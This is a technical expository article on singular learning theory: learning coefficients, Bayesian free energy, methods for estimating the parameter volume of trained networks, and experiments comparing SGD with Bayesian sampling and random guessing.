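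A change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a Jacobian. If the change and its inverse are both smooth, the Jacobian is smooth and never zero, so the same argument applies. Varadarajan and colleagues use the similar fact that two losses have the same λ and m if one always lies between two positive multiples of the other. Squared error and relative entropy therefore give the same λ and m when they bound each other in this way.

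The exponent λ can change when these conditions fail. For example, if we write w = u³ and use the flat measure in u, the loss w² becomes u⁶ and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. This change of coordinates has an inverse, but the inverse isn't smooth at zero. Floating-point numbers cause a similar problem for f(x) = abx, because their density, roughly 1/|ab|, grows without limit as the slope ab approaches zero. Without a cutoff on the weights, V(ε) is still infinite under the flat measure, so there is no exponent to compare.

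Finite and continuous symmetries affect the law differently. Reordering M different neurons gives M! separate copies of the same region, which multiplies c by M! and leaves λ unchanged. A continuous symmetry creates a free direction, along which the loss does not change. On AXRP, Murfet gives the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss, near its minimum, is a sum of eight squares, which leaves two free directions. Its λ is half the number of squares, or 4. With no free directions it would be 5, so each one lowers λ by 1/2. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 whatever the model has to learn.

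Symmetry is only one source of a low λ. The loss w⁴ has no continuous symmetry, yet its λ is half that of w² because w⁴ rises more slowly near zero.

### The learning coefficient of an attention head

Exact values of λ are rare for the parts of modern networks, but in 2026 Varadarajan and colleagues found one for an attention head. The head has to learn a target for the product of its query and key matrices, which have d rows and k columns each. If the target has the full rank k, the k² free directions described earlier give

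λ = (2dk - k²)/2, with m = 1

With d = 64 and k = 8, the two matrices contain 1,024 weights. Without the symmetry, λ would be half of that, 512, but the 64 free directions reduce it to 480. For the larger head discussed earlier, with d = 768 and k = 64, λ is 47,104 instead of 49,152. The symmetry lowers λ by only a few per cent.

A target of lower rank makes a bigger difference. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a target of rank 4 uses half of what the smaller head can do. The general formula for a target of rank r is

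λ = r(2d - r)/2 + [(d - r)(k - r) - ⌊(k - r)²/4⌋]/2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and m is 2 if k - r is odd and 1 otherwise. For r = 4, λ is 366:

| Directions in weight space | Number | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rises as a square | 496 | 248 |
| Loss depends on a product of two small matrices | 480 | 118 |
| Loss does not change | 48 | 0 |

The middle row comes from the unused columns, which are zero in both matrices. Changing one matrix's unused columns has no effect while the other's are zero, as with a and b at a slope of zero. The usual shortcuts give wrong values here, since subtracting the 64 symmetry directions from the number of weights would again give 480, and counting only the directions in which the loss is curved would give 248.

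The result is narrow. Varadarajan and colleagues study a graph transformer in which only the query and key matrices are trained and another network of the same design supplies the targets. They assume that any change to the product of these matrices detectably changes the attention pattern. For lower ranks, they set the unused columns to zero and do not calculate λ for configurations that give the same product with nonzero columns that cancel each other.

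### Trading loss against volume

The learning coefficient matters to a Bayesian because it enters the evidence, Z, which is the average over the prior of exp(-n × training loss) for n examples. Parameters whose excess loss is well below 1/n keep nearly all their weight in this average, and those far above 1/n lose nearly all of it. So Z is roughly exp(-nL) V(1/n), where L is the training loss at the best parameter. Taking logarithms gives Watanabe's free energy formula, which Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state as

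-ln Z = nL + λ ln n - (m - 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

The remainder contains -ln c and random variation from the data. (The earlier dictionary between heat and learning used this free energy divided by the number of examples.)

We can also apply the formula to the neighbourhood of a single solution, using that solution's loss and "local" learning coefficient. A solution with lower free energy has higher posterior probability, so among solutions with the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lowest λ. *Patterning* (2026) calls this "internal model selection".

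When the losses differ, the preference depends on n. Suppose one solution's loss is higher by 0.001 but its λ is lower by 2. The higher loss reduces the log odds in its favour by 0.001n, and the lower λ increases them by 2 ln n. With 10,000 examples, these terms are 10 and 18.4, so if we ignore the remainder, the odds in its favour are exp(8.4), or about 4,500 to 1. The two terms are equal at n of about 20,000. With 50,000 examples, they are 50 and 21.6, and the odds against it are about 2 × 10^12 to 1.

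Murfet describes Bayesian learning in singular models as a series of such changes. The posterior first settles on a crude solution with a low λ, then jumps to more accurate, more complex ones as data accumulate. In a regular model, the posterior narrows around one parameter value. Whether training by SGD follows the same pattern is a separate question.

The learning coefficient also determines how well the posterior predicts. For large n, the expected excess loss on a new example is about λ/n. In a regular model this is d/(2n), or 1/(2n) per parameter, as before. For the small attention head with 100,000 examples, it is 0.0048 if the target has rank 8 and 0.0037 if it has rank 4.

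### How much data is enough?

The formula describes what happens as n goes to infinity, but for any actual n the neglected constant may determine the outcome. In the example, the net advantage of the less accurate solution, 2 ln n - 0.001n, peaks at 13.2 when n is 2,000. If the other solution's constant is more than exp(13.2), or about 540,000, times as large, the less accurate solution has no advantage at any n. In a network with 1,000 weights, a region only about 1.3% wider in every direction has 540,000 times the volume.

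A loss can also look singular when it is not. In w⁴ + 10^-6 w², the second term is larger when |w| is below 0.001, so the exact λ is 1/2. The loss at |w| = 0.001 is about 10^-12, and at larger tolerances the volume scales as if λ were 1/4. Since n examples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, it would take around a trillion examples to detect the true value.

Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that this is normal for real networks. Almost any small imperfection in the loss removes an exact singularity, except for the part that the architecture's symmetries guarantee. In the worst case, the number of examples needed before the formula becomes reliable grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

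If the attention head's target product has four strong components and four very weak ones, its rank is 8 and its λ is 480, even though it would behave much like a rank-4 target until there was enough data to detect the weak ones. Vaintrob considers matrices from trained networks, in which the strength of the i-th component falls off gradually, roughly as i^-α with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no gap between strong and negligible components. Vaintrob argues that treating every component past some cutoff as zero fails to predict the free energy, and even gives the wrong power law.

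Vaintrob's other example is a network that learns modular addition. Mean field theory, a method from physics, gives a prediction of its free energy that matches experiments. The leading term comes from how the weights of many neurons are distributed, not from a neighbourhood of any one singularity. Its coefficient is irrational, whereas λ is always rational. Vaintrob still values the measurements that researchers make under the name of singular learning theory, but regards them as thermodynamic quantities that don't depend on the theory's limit.

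ReLU networks pose another difficulty because their loss is not analytic. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, compares the theory's picture with the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along two crossing lines. If x and y lie between -1 and 1, the square within 0.1 of the crossing point in each direction contains about 10% of the volume where the loss is below ε, however small ε is. For the analytic loss x²y², which is zero on the same lines, the square's share is 18% at ε = 10^-4 and 69% at ε = 10^-12, and it approaches 100% as ε shrinks. Smooth functions can approximate a ReLU closely, but Skalse doubts that conclusions about their infinite-data limit carry over to ReLU networks.

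Murfet replied in a comment on Skalse's essay that only experiments can show whether an asymptotic formula is useful at a given n. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly low n in a small model that Murfet and others had studied. This is a fair answer for small models, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula works for large ones. Murfet acknowledged on AXRP that unknown lower-order terms could prevent the predicted jumps.

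### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse's main objection would stand even with unlimited data. It concerns a model with 15 parameters that can represent any polynomial of degree four or less:

f(x) = θ1 x⁴ + θ2θ3 x³ + θ4θ5θ6 x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10 x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. We would normally guess the constant, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, since it leaves the most parameters free to move. If so, a Bayesian learner with this model would prefer complicated functions, even though it satisfies all the assumptions of singular learning theory.

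The example needs a correction. If every input is 1, only the sum of the five coefficients matters, and λ is 1/2 for all five functions. If the inputs vary, each coefficient has to be right separately and contributes 1/2, whether or not its target is zero, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The volume of x⁴ grows relative to that of the constant, but only as the fourth power of ln n.

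A smaller model illustrates Skalse's point better. Let f(x) = a³ + bx⁴, with varied inputs. Near the constant function 1, where a = 1 and b = 0, the loss is quadratic in both parameters and λ is 1. Near x⁴, where a = 0 and b = 1, an error in a affects the function only through a³. The loss then contains a⁶, which contributes 1/6 to λ, while b still contributes 1/2, so λ is 2/3. The more complicated function has the lower λ only because the model cubes a. At a tolerance of 10^-6, the difference of 1/3 in λ gives x⁴ about 100 times more volume.

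The polynomial also shows that λ depends on the data. The same function in the same model has a λ of 1/2 if all inputs are 1 and 5/2 if they vary. In a reply to Skalse, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam stressed that λ depends jointly on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions. It cannot measure a function's complexity independently of a model and a source of data.

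Even with all of these fixed, λ can differ between configurations with the same behaviour. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies computer programs whose instructions have a small chance of being misread. It shows that programs with identical outputs can have different local geometry, and that built-in error correction puts an upper limit on λ. Suppose a program reads one symbol of its code once, misreads it with probability w, and gives a wrong answer whenever it does. The squared error is w². If the program instead reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, the probability of a wrong answer is about 3w², so the squared error is about 9w⁴, and λ for that symbol falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The more robust program has more volume around it, though it may well be longer.

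Murfet accepted that the learning coefficient λ is not a measure of a function's intrinsic complexity. Kolmogorov complexity measures how many bits it takes to specify a program from scratch, while λ measures how many more it takes to refine a parameter that is already almost right. Each time we halve ε, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so we need λ more bits to locate a good enough parameter. In Skalse's kind of model, refining a complicated function may take few bits. Murfet also conceded that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. It comes closer to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all.

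Skalse expected low λ to go with simple functions in actual neural networks, and two examples support this. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends in it. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can change without changing the function. Simpler functions therefore leave the parameters more freedom. In the attention head, the exact λ rises from 248 for a target of rank 0 to 480 for one of rank 8. But both examples depend on how these networks use their parameters. Skalse objected that the general theorems leave this out, and that once we know it, we can explain generalisation without the theorems.

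### Learning coefficients and description length

Later work has made Murfet's comparison with description length more exact. Urdshals and colleagues consider a sender who wants to transmit n observations to a receiver who has the same model. The sender first names one distribution from a shared list and then encodes the data with it. A distribution gets a short name if many parameters produce something close to it. Specifically, the length of the name is the logarithm of the total parameter volume divided by the volume for that distribution. If the tolerance shrinks as 1/n, the message is longer than the best code for someone who knows the true distribution by

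λ ln n - (m - 1) ln ln n + a bounded remainder

where dividing by ln 2 converts the length to bits. With a million examples, the leading term is about 2,300 bits shorter for the rank-4 attention target than for one of rank 8. Jeffreys' prior would instead give equally long names to all distinguishable distributions. Urdshals and colleagues reject that choice deliberately, because they want the code to reflect the model's own bias. They also report that language models with a higher estimated λ are harder to compress.

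This description length still assumes a shared model. Troiani and Murfet relate λ to the Solomonoff distribution, which covers all computable models. The distribution assigns a string of data the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits, prints something that begins with that string. Short programs contribute most to this probability, because a program of ℓ bits has probability 2^-ℓ.

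Their proof constructs a single program for any suitable model. The program draws a parameter from the prior by choosing smaller and smaller cells of the parameter space, and prints simulated data as it goes. By the t-th observation, the cells are so small that rounding changes the log probability by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the program's probability of printing any given data is within a factor of 5.2 of the evidence. The Solomonoff code length is therefore at most nL + λ ln n - (m - 1) ln ln n plus a bounded remainder, which includes the length of the model's description.

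This is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. If the true slope of a line is exactly 1, a program that specifies the slope needs a fixed number of bits, whereas λ ln n keeps growing with n. A low λ guarantees a fairly short description once we have counted the bits needed to specify the model, but a shorter one may exist even when λ is high.

For a finite amount of data, we can drop the exponent and use the volume itself. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, starts with any configuration that predicts well and asks what fraction of the prior's volume matches its log probabilities to within ε bits on every possible input. Over n examples, the expected total error of Bayesian learning is at most that configuration's own error plus

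nε + log2(1/fraction)

If the fraction is 2^-1000 at a tolerance of 0.001 bits, the total extra loss over 100,000 examples is at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per example. The bound holds for any n, and new inputs don't have to resemble the old ones, because the match must hold on all of them. But unlike λ, the fraction changes with the range and shape of the prior, because it includes the constant c.

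## How much volume does a trained network occupy?

For most networks, nobody can calculate the constant c or the exponent λ exactly, so researchers estimate them by changing a trained network's weights and recording how its outputs or loss change. Some methods estimate the volume itself, which depends on the chosen measure, while others estimate only the exponent, which is in theory independent of that choice.

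### Moving outwards from a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start at a trained network's weights, move in a random direction until the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount, and record the distance r. They measure the change as the relative entropy between the original and altered networks' predictions, averaged over a sample of inputs. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This measure doesn't use the correct answers, so the cutoff limits changes in the network's behaviour whether or not they make its predictions worse.

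The points within reach in all directions form the network's local neighbourhood. If the network has d parameters, the volume of the neighbourhood is

V = V_ball × (average of r^d over all directions)

where V_ball is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Huang and colleagues had used this formula in 2020, with a cutoff on the training loss instead.

This volume can be infinite. In one of Scherlis and Belrose's networks, which reads handwritten digits, several pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without effect. They therefore measure volume using the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights. For each direction, they replace r^d with an integral of the Gaussian density, multiplied by t^(d-1), over distances t from 0 to r. The result is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would fall in the neighbourhood.

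### Why a few long directions dominate

In a network with a million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10^4321, times as much to the average. The average is therefore practically equal to the largest value in the sample, but a random sample is very unlikely to include the longest directions.

An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half has the same volume as a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, √10 or about 3.16. But a random direction has a component along every axis, so the short axes limit the distance from the center to the surface, which is typically only about 1.41. The volume estimated from a typical direction is therefore about 10^352 times too small. Individual estimates vary by a factor of about 10^10, so another thousand directions would hardly help.

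Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem with importance sampling, which picks long directions more often and corrects for the resulting bias. They multiply each random direction by a matrix that stretches the flat directions and shrinks the steep ones without changing volume. For the ellipsoid, the best matrix stretches the long axes by √10 and shrinks the short ones by the same factor. After the correction, every direction gives exactly the right volume.

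For large networks, they build the matrix from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps for each weight. In the small digit network, this worked about as well as the diagonal of the Hessian. The full Hessian, which in theory contains more information, gave almost no improvement, and they do not know why.

Large overestimates are very unlikely because the estimate is an average of positive numbers and has the right expected value, so its chance of being 10^m times too high is at most one in 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the largest estimate as the most accurate, but they cannot tell how far it still is from the true volume.

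### The volume of a language model

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That is almost 12 powers of ten per parameter, but a 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits, so the precision of the weights alone can't explain the result. The rest must come from weights that training has moved far outside their starting range, from the method's underestimate, or both.

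The choice of cutoff has a fairly small effect on the exponent of the probability. The estimated volume of Pythia grew roughly as ε^(d/2), where ε is the cutoff. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would therefore multiply the probability by about 10^15,500,000, changing its exponent from −360 million to about −345 million.

We would expect an exponent of d/2 from a regular model, which has no degeneracy. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the Gaussian measure hides the flat directions, or that relative entropy has fewer of them than the training loss. The sampling could also produce this exponent by itself. Suppose the loss is w_1² and a second weight has no effect. In a direction with component u_1 along the first weight, the loss reaches ε at distance r = √ε/|u_1|, so r² grows in proportion to ε. But if we limit the range of the second weight, the volume grows only as √ε. Typical directions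 in a large network also have some component along a steep axis, so they can give an exponent of d/2 even if most axes are flat.

### Generalising and memorising

Pythia's estimated volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then fell smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose had expected this, because a network that has learned more should take more information to specify.

They also compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. One was "poisoned", meaning its training also rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both versions fitted the clean training images, but the poisoned one did worse on new images and ended with a smaller estimated volume. Its estimated volume was larger than the other's until about 30,000 training steps. Its final volume was also smaller when they measured it on the clean training images, on which the two networks behave alike.

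Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that networks that generalise well do not always have large volumes. They used the older method, with a uniform measure and 500 random directions, and scaled each direction to match the size of the weights in each layer. Poisoned networks again had smaller volumes. But Fan and colleagues also trained one network on 60 handwritten digits and another on 60,000, then measured both volumes using the loss on the 60 digits. The one trained on 60 had the larger volume, even though networks trained on so few digits classify only about 68% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% for those trained on the full set.

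Both comparisons make sense if the volume depends mainly on how much a network has had to fit. More training examples shrink the volume whether their labels are right or wrong, although Fan and colleagues found that wrong labels shrink it more. In their image networks, the longest distance fell as a power of the number of training examples. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, the exponent was about -0.18, so ten times as much data shortened the distance by about a third.

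A similar pattern appeared in "grokking", where a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise much later. In a network learning modular arithmetic, the volume shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data. The training loss hardly changed over this period, while accuracy on new problems rose sharply. We therefore cannot tell from a small volume whether a network has memorised its data or found a general rule.

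### Estimating the exponent with a random walk

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ from the average loss of configurations near the trained one, w*. They sample a nearby configuration w with probability proportional to

exp(-nβL(w) - γ‖w - w*‖²/2)

where L is the average loss on n training examples. The second term keeps the samples close to w*, and γ sets how strongly. The inverse temperature β is 1/ln n, lower than the value of 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference, so the samples spread out further. The estimate is

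λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples - loss at w*)

If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives an estimate of λ. For a loss of w², the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), and for w⁴ it is half as much. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average excess loss of 0.001 gives an estimate for λ of about 72.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that takes SGD steps with added noise and a slight pull back towards w*. In their tests on linear networks, they used batches of 500, set γ to 1, took 10,000 to 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%.

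The step size needs the most care. If it is too small, the walk does not spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. If γ is too large, the walk reflects the pull towards w* more than the shape of the loss. The estimate can be negative if the walk moves into a region with a lower loss than w*.

For a ReLU network with 1.86 million parameters that classifies handwritten digits, λ̂ was about 1,000, whereas λ would be about 932,000 in a regular model of that size. With 60,000 training images, the formula above implies that the sampled networks' excess loss averages about 0.18 when the estimate is 1,000. The estimate therefore describes how the volume grows at that tolerance, which may differ from how it grows in the limit that defines λ.

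Unlike the true λ, the estimate can depend on how we scale the weights, because γ and the step size refer to distances between weights. Lau and colleagues tested this by rescaling two adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate did not change, but they had adjusted the sampler by hand to compensate for the known rescaling. In practice, the sampler would have to learn this adjustment.

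### Checking the estimates against known values

Deep linear networks are the main test case because their learning coefficients (λ) are known exactly. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with theory for networks of up to 100 million parameters. But they compared each estimate with the lowest λ among all the best configurations, which can be lower than λ at the configuration they tested.

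Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing configurations whose own λ they could calculate. "Special" configurations are the most degenerate and have the lowest λ, and they tested these in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. "Generic" configurations are usually less degenerate, but their λ is so hard to compute that they tested them only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

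They tested five samplers, each on 100 learning problems with a million data points. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size. But many runs of plain SGLD failed at the step sizes where it was accurate. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, based on the training methods RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks by λ more reliably, which matters because many studies only look at whether λ rises or falls during training.

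The errors depended on the type of configuration. In the smaller networks, plain SGLD estimated λ accurately at generic configurations but underestimated it at special ones. The two adaptive samplers consistently overestimated λ at generic configurations, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Comparing two networks could therefore be misleading if one is more degenerate than the other.

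No theorem guarantees that these samplers work in such networks. The usual proofs assume that the slope of the loss does not grow too fast far from the minimum. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails as soon as there are two layers. Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the best configurations, counted at the nearby point where that number is smallest. The loss w⁴ is an exception to this rule, because its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. The samplers' accuracy on linear networks is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how large their error is in a language model.

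### Counting the directions that matter

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measure degeneracy as a number of directions. They rank directions in weight space by how much each one changes a trained network's outputs. Starting from a reference configuration, such as all weights at zero, they restore the trained weights along only the first k directions. The smallest k that brings performance back to a chosen level is the "behavioural recovery rank".

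One experiment trained small ReLU networks to imitate a "teacher" network with 10 hidden neurons. Each neuron added to the student network brought 21 parameters. The rank grew by 10.8 directions per added neuron until the student was as wide as the teacher, and by only 1.7 after that, so nearly all of the parameters added beyond that width were redundant. But with a much stricter performance target, the rank kept growing.

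Pruning did not remove most of this redundancy. Matveev and colleagues tried deleting the smallest weights, whole neurons, and the weights with the least estimated effect. With all three methods, the number of parameters they had to keep continued to grow as the networks became wider than the teacher. The redundant directions apparently combine many weights, so deleting weights one at a time does not isolate them. When the team recalculated the output layer after each deletion, the number stopped growing if they deleted whole neurons, but not with the other two methods. They did not retrain the networks after pruning, and retraining might have allowed them to delete more.

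On handwritten digits, the rank did not level off in this way. As the networks grew from 26,506 to 152,970 parameters, the rank grew roughly in proportion, although final accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%. The rank was still a small fraction of the number of parameters.

The recovery rank does not require a measure, but it depends on how the weights are scaled. For example, the network f(x) = abx computes y = x at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (a, b) = (10, 0.1), but with a reference of (0, 0), the rank is 1 for the first configuration and 2 for the second. At (1, 1), the direction that changes the output most is (1, 1) itself, so restoring the weights along it recovers the slope of 1. At (10, 0.1), the direction that changes the output most is nearly parallel to the b axis. Restoring the weights along it gives about (0.002, 0.2), with a slope of only 0.0004, so we need both directions.

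### Regions that local methods miss

Moving in straight lines also leaves out much of the volume. For f(x) = abx, the parameters that give a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 form an infinite curved strip, but straight lines from (1, 1) that stay inside it reach no further than a = 2.04. The local volume is therefore at best a lower bound on the total volume of a behaviour, even if we measure every direction perfectly.

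A layer of 1,000 different neurons has about 10^2,567 relabelled copies, but including them would barely change an exponent of 360 million. Missing regions that are not copies of each other could add much more volume, and nobody knows how many there are. In some of Fan and colleagues' experiments on modular arithmetic and on separating points arranged in spirals, training found regions with smaller volumes than those of networks trained on more data. They suggest that these small regions may be so numerous that their combined volume is larger, but their method measures only one region at a time.

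Random walks can follow a curved region, but they stay near their starting point. The theory behind the estimator assumes the samples come from a bounded neighbourhood with a definite edge. In practice, the pull towards w* and the length of the walk determine how far the samples spread. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard identifying the region the walk effectively covers as a central open problem.

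## Does training select behaviours in proportion to their volume?

Under some conditions, SGD reaches each behaviour about as often as we would by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. The agreement is best in very wide networks on easy tasks. It is poor when there are few training examples or when training changes the hidden layers a lot. Volume cannot fully explain the outcome, because it also depends on where training starts and how the weights move.

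### How volume could matter

Volume could determine the outcome of training through thermal equilibrium. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes the ideal case, Langevin dynamics, in which the weights move downhill on the loss while random noise, equally strong in every direction, perturbs them. If the noise has the right strength, the probability that the weights end up in a given region equals that region's posterior probability. The chance of finding them near a particular minimum is then proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which is the prior times the likelihood, integrated over the region around it.

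SGD differs from this ideal because its noise comes from the choice of batch. The noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and it changes as the weights move. If a network fits every example exactly, the gradient of every batch is zero, so the noise disappears and the weights stop moving.

Volume could also matter if training doesn't reach equilibrium. If we train from random starts, the probability of a behaviour is the total probability of the starting weights that lead to it. Similarly, the probability of a jammed packing is proportional to the volume of its basin, the set of starting arrangements that lead to it. But these starting weights differ from the weights that already fit the data. Counting the weights that fit the data predicts how likely each behaviour is only if the count is proportional to the size of the behaviour's basin, and no general theorem guarantees that.

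Training clearly fails two of the four conditions that a gas in a sealed container meets, because it neither preserves volume nor keeps exploring. For the network f(x) = abx with loss (ab - 1)², gradient descent in very small steps shrinks a patch of configurations around a minimum at a relative rate equal to the largest curvature there. A patch at (a, b) = (10, 0.1) therefore shrinks about 50 times as fast as one at (1, 1). Because training fails these conditions, the case for using the count of configurations rests almost entirely on experiments.

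### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on a Boolean function with two variants of SGD. The networks learned individual functions with probabilities close to those given by an approximate Bayesian posterior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) extended the comparison to images.

In the main experiment, Mingard and three co-authors trained a three-layer ReLU network with a width of 1,024 to sort 10,000 handwritten digits into two classes. They repeated the training from about 100,000 random starts and stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training digit correctly. Two trained networks counted as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test digits. The researchers then drew about 100,000 functions from the Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network.

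A single function, which misclassified one test digit, made up about half of each sample. The average errors were close, at 1.88% and 1.61%, and functions that were common in one sample were usually common in the other. The team concluded that the posterior mainly determines what SGD finds, while settings such as the batch size have a secondary effect.

Two accurate methods will often give the same labels to 100 images, so some agreement is unsurprising, but accuracy alone does not guarantee it. Another approximation, the neural tangent kernel, treats the network as linear in its weights. Its average error was similar, at 1.69%, yet it gave probabilities of roughly 10^-5 or less to two functions that SGD found about 5% of the time.

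Even where the agreement was good, the two probabilities were not equal. Mingard summarises the pattern as log P_opt ≈ a log P_B + constant, where P_opt is the probability that training finds a function and P_B is the function's posterior probability. The factor a is usually 1 or slightly more. When it is above 1, training exaggerates the preference for large volumes. If a is 1.2, for example, a function with ten times the posterior probability of another turns up about 16 times as often.

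Later experiments in Mingard's thesis found larger differences. A convolutional network and its Bayesian counterpart reached about 85% and 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but they made different mistakes. The Bayesian sampler misclassified two test images about 75% of the time, while the trained network misclassified them about 5% of the time. No value of *a* can explain this, so the two methods must prefer different functions.

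Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning, in which training changes what the hidden layers compute. Training barely changes this in the infinitely wide network used for the comparison. In another experiment, a five-layer convolutional network learned to classify handwritten digits. Its final layer needed at least 1,000 inputs to fit the training data when the hidden layers were frozen at their random starting weights, but 20 were enough when all the layers were trained.

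Training can also differ from sampling without learning new features. Mingard used Adam to train five-layer tanh networks with large starting weights, which give the networks a weak bias towards simple functions. At σ_w = 5, functions drawn from the posterior misclassified 41% of test digits on average, while the trained networks misclassified 9.8%. A majority vote over many draws would also have been wrong on about 10%. Adam apparently found something close to the average of the posterior rather than a typical sample from it.

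### Training by guessing

A more direct test is to find networks without using gradients. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with a method called guess and check. It draws every weight at random between -1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise starts again.

Chiang and colleagues gave LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, between 2 and 32 images from two classes. Larger training sets were impractical, because even 32 images would take about four billion guesses to fit if random networks labelled each image at random with even odds.

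The network could classify all the training images correctly while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks generalised much better than linear models, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with the same loss. The team proposed the "volume hypothesis", that good solutions fill much more of the weight space than bad ones. They also tried two gradient-free searches on larger training sets, one that changes a single weight at a time and one that tries random points near the best so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, but the team acknowledged that they do not test the volume hypothesis directly.

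Teney and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture rather than the loss. The result still holds if we change the loss function, but it disappears if we replace the network with one that has no bias towards simple functions.

The comparison with SGD also had a weakness, because Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, after rescaling the weights to a standard size. They noted that SGD did much better without that restriction, since guessing mostly finds networks with a high loss.

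Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had also put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between -1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the smaller starting weights that are standard, SGD reached 96.3%.

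Guessing did not improve, because multiplying a whole layer of this network by a positive number does not change which class gets the higher score. Scale does affect SGD. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish once every example is classified correctly, and SGD practically stops even if some examples are very close to the decision boundary. Peleg and Hein concluded that the functions SGD finds from a good initialization occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

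They then made the networks wider or deeper. If a change affects SGD and guessing alike, the cause is probably the architecture, but if it affects only SGD, the cause is the optimiser. Extra width improved SGD and hardly affected guessing, while extra depth made both worse. In these experiments, the benefit of width therefore came from the optimiser and the harm of depth from the architecture.

This pattern does not always hold. In matrix factorisation, a common test problem, guess and check provably generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

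### The effect of more data

Sixteen training images rule out few functions, so in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko asked what happens with more data. They wanted to explain why Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues. The latter had estimated volumes for larger training sets and found that, in many models, most of the parameter volume that fits the data consists of networks that generalise at least as well as those SGD finds.

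Pakman and colleagues used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each of which could be only -1 or 1. Such a network has finitely many configurations, so the researchers could estimate how many there were of each kind without choosing a measure. They used the Wang-Landau method, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate, g, of how many configurations have each combination of training and test accuracy. If a flip leads from a combination with estimate g to one with estimate g', the walk accepts it with probability g/g', or always if g' is smaller than g. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits every combination about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts.

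The team used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Across three architectures and two datasets, SGD's advantage over the most common kind of configuration that fits the training data generally shrank as the training set grew. Both earlier groups could therefore be right for the amounts of data they studied.

As the training set grows, the optimiser should have less room to improve on a random choice of parameters that fit the data, because inaccurate functions become less likely to fit. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits 16 random examples with probability 0.19, but 600 with probability about 10^-28. Such a function can occupy much of the volume that fits a large training set only if it started with enormously more volume than more accurate functions.

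Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a related result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They draw a network uniformly from all those of width W and depth D that fit n examples, with every weight between -M and M. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true function, the random network's error rate is at most about

wdWD/n

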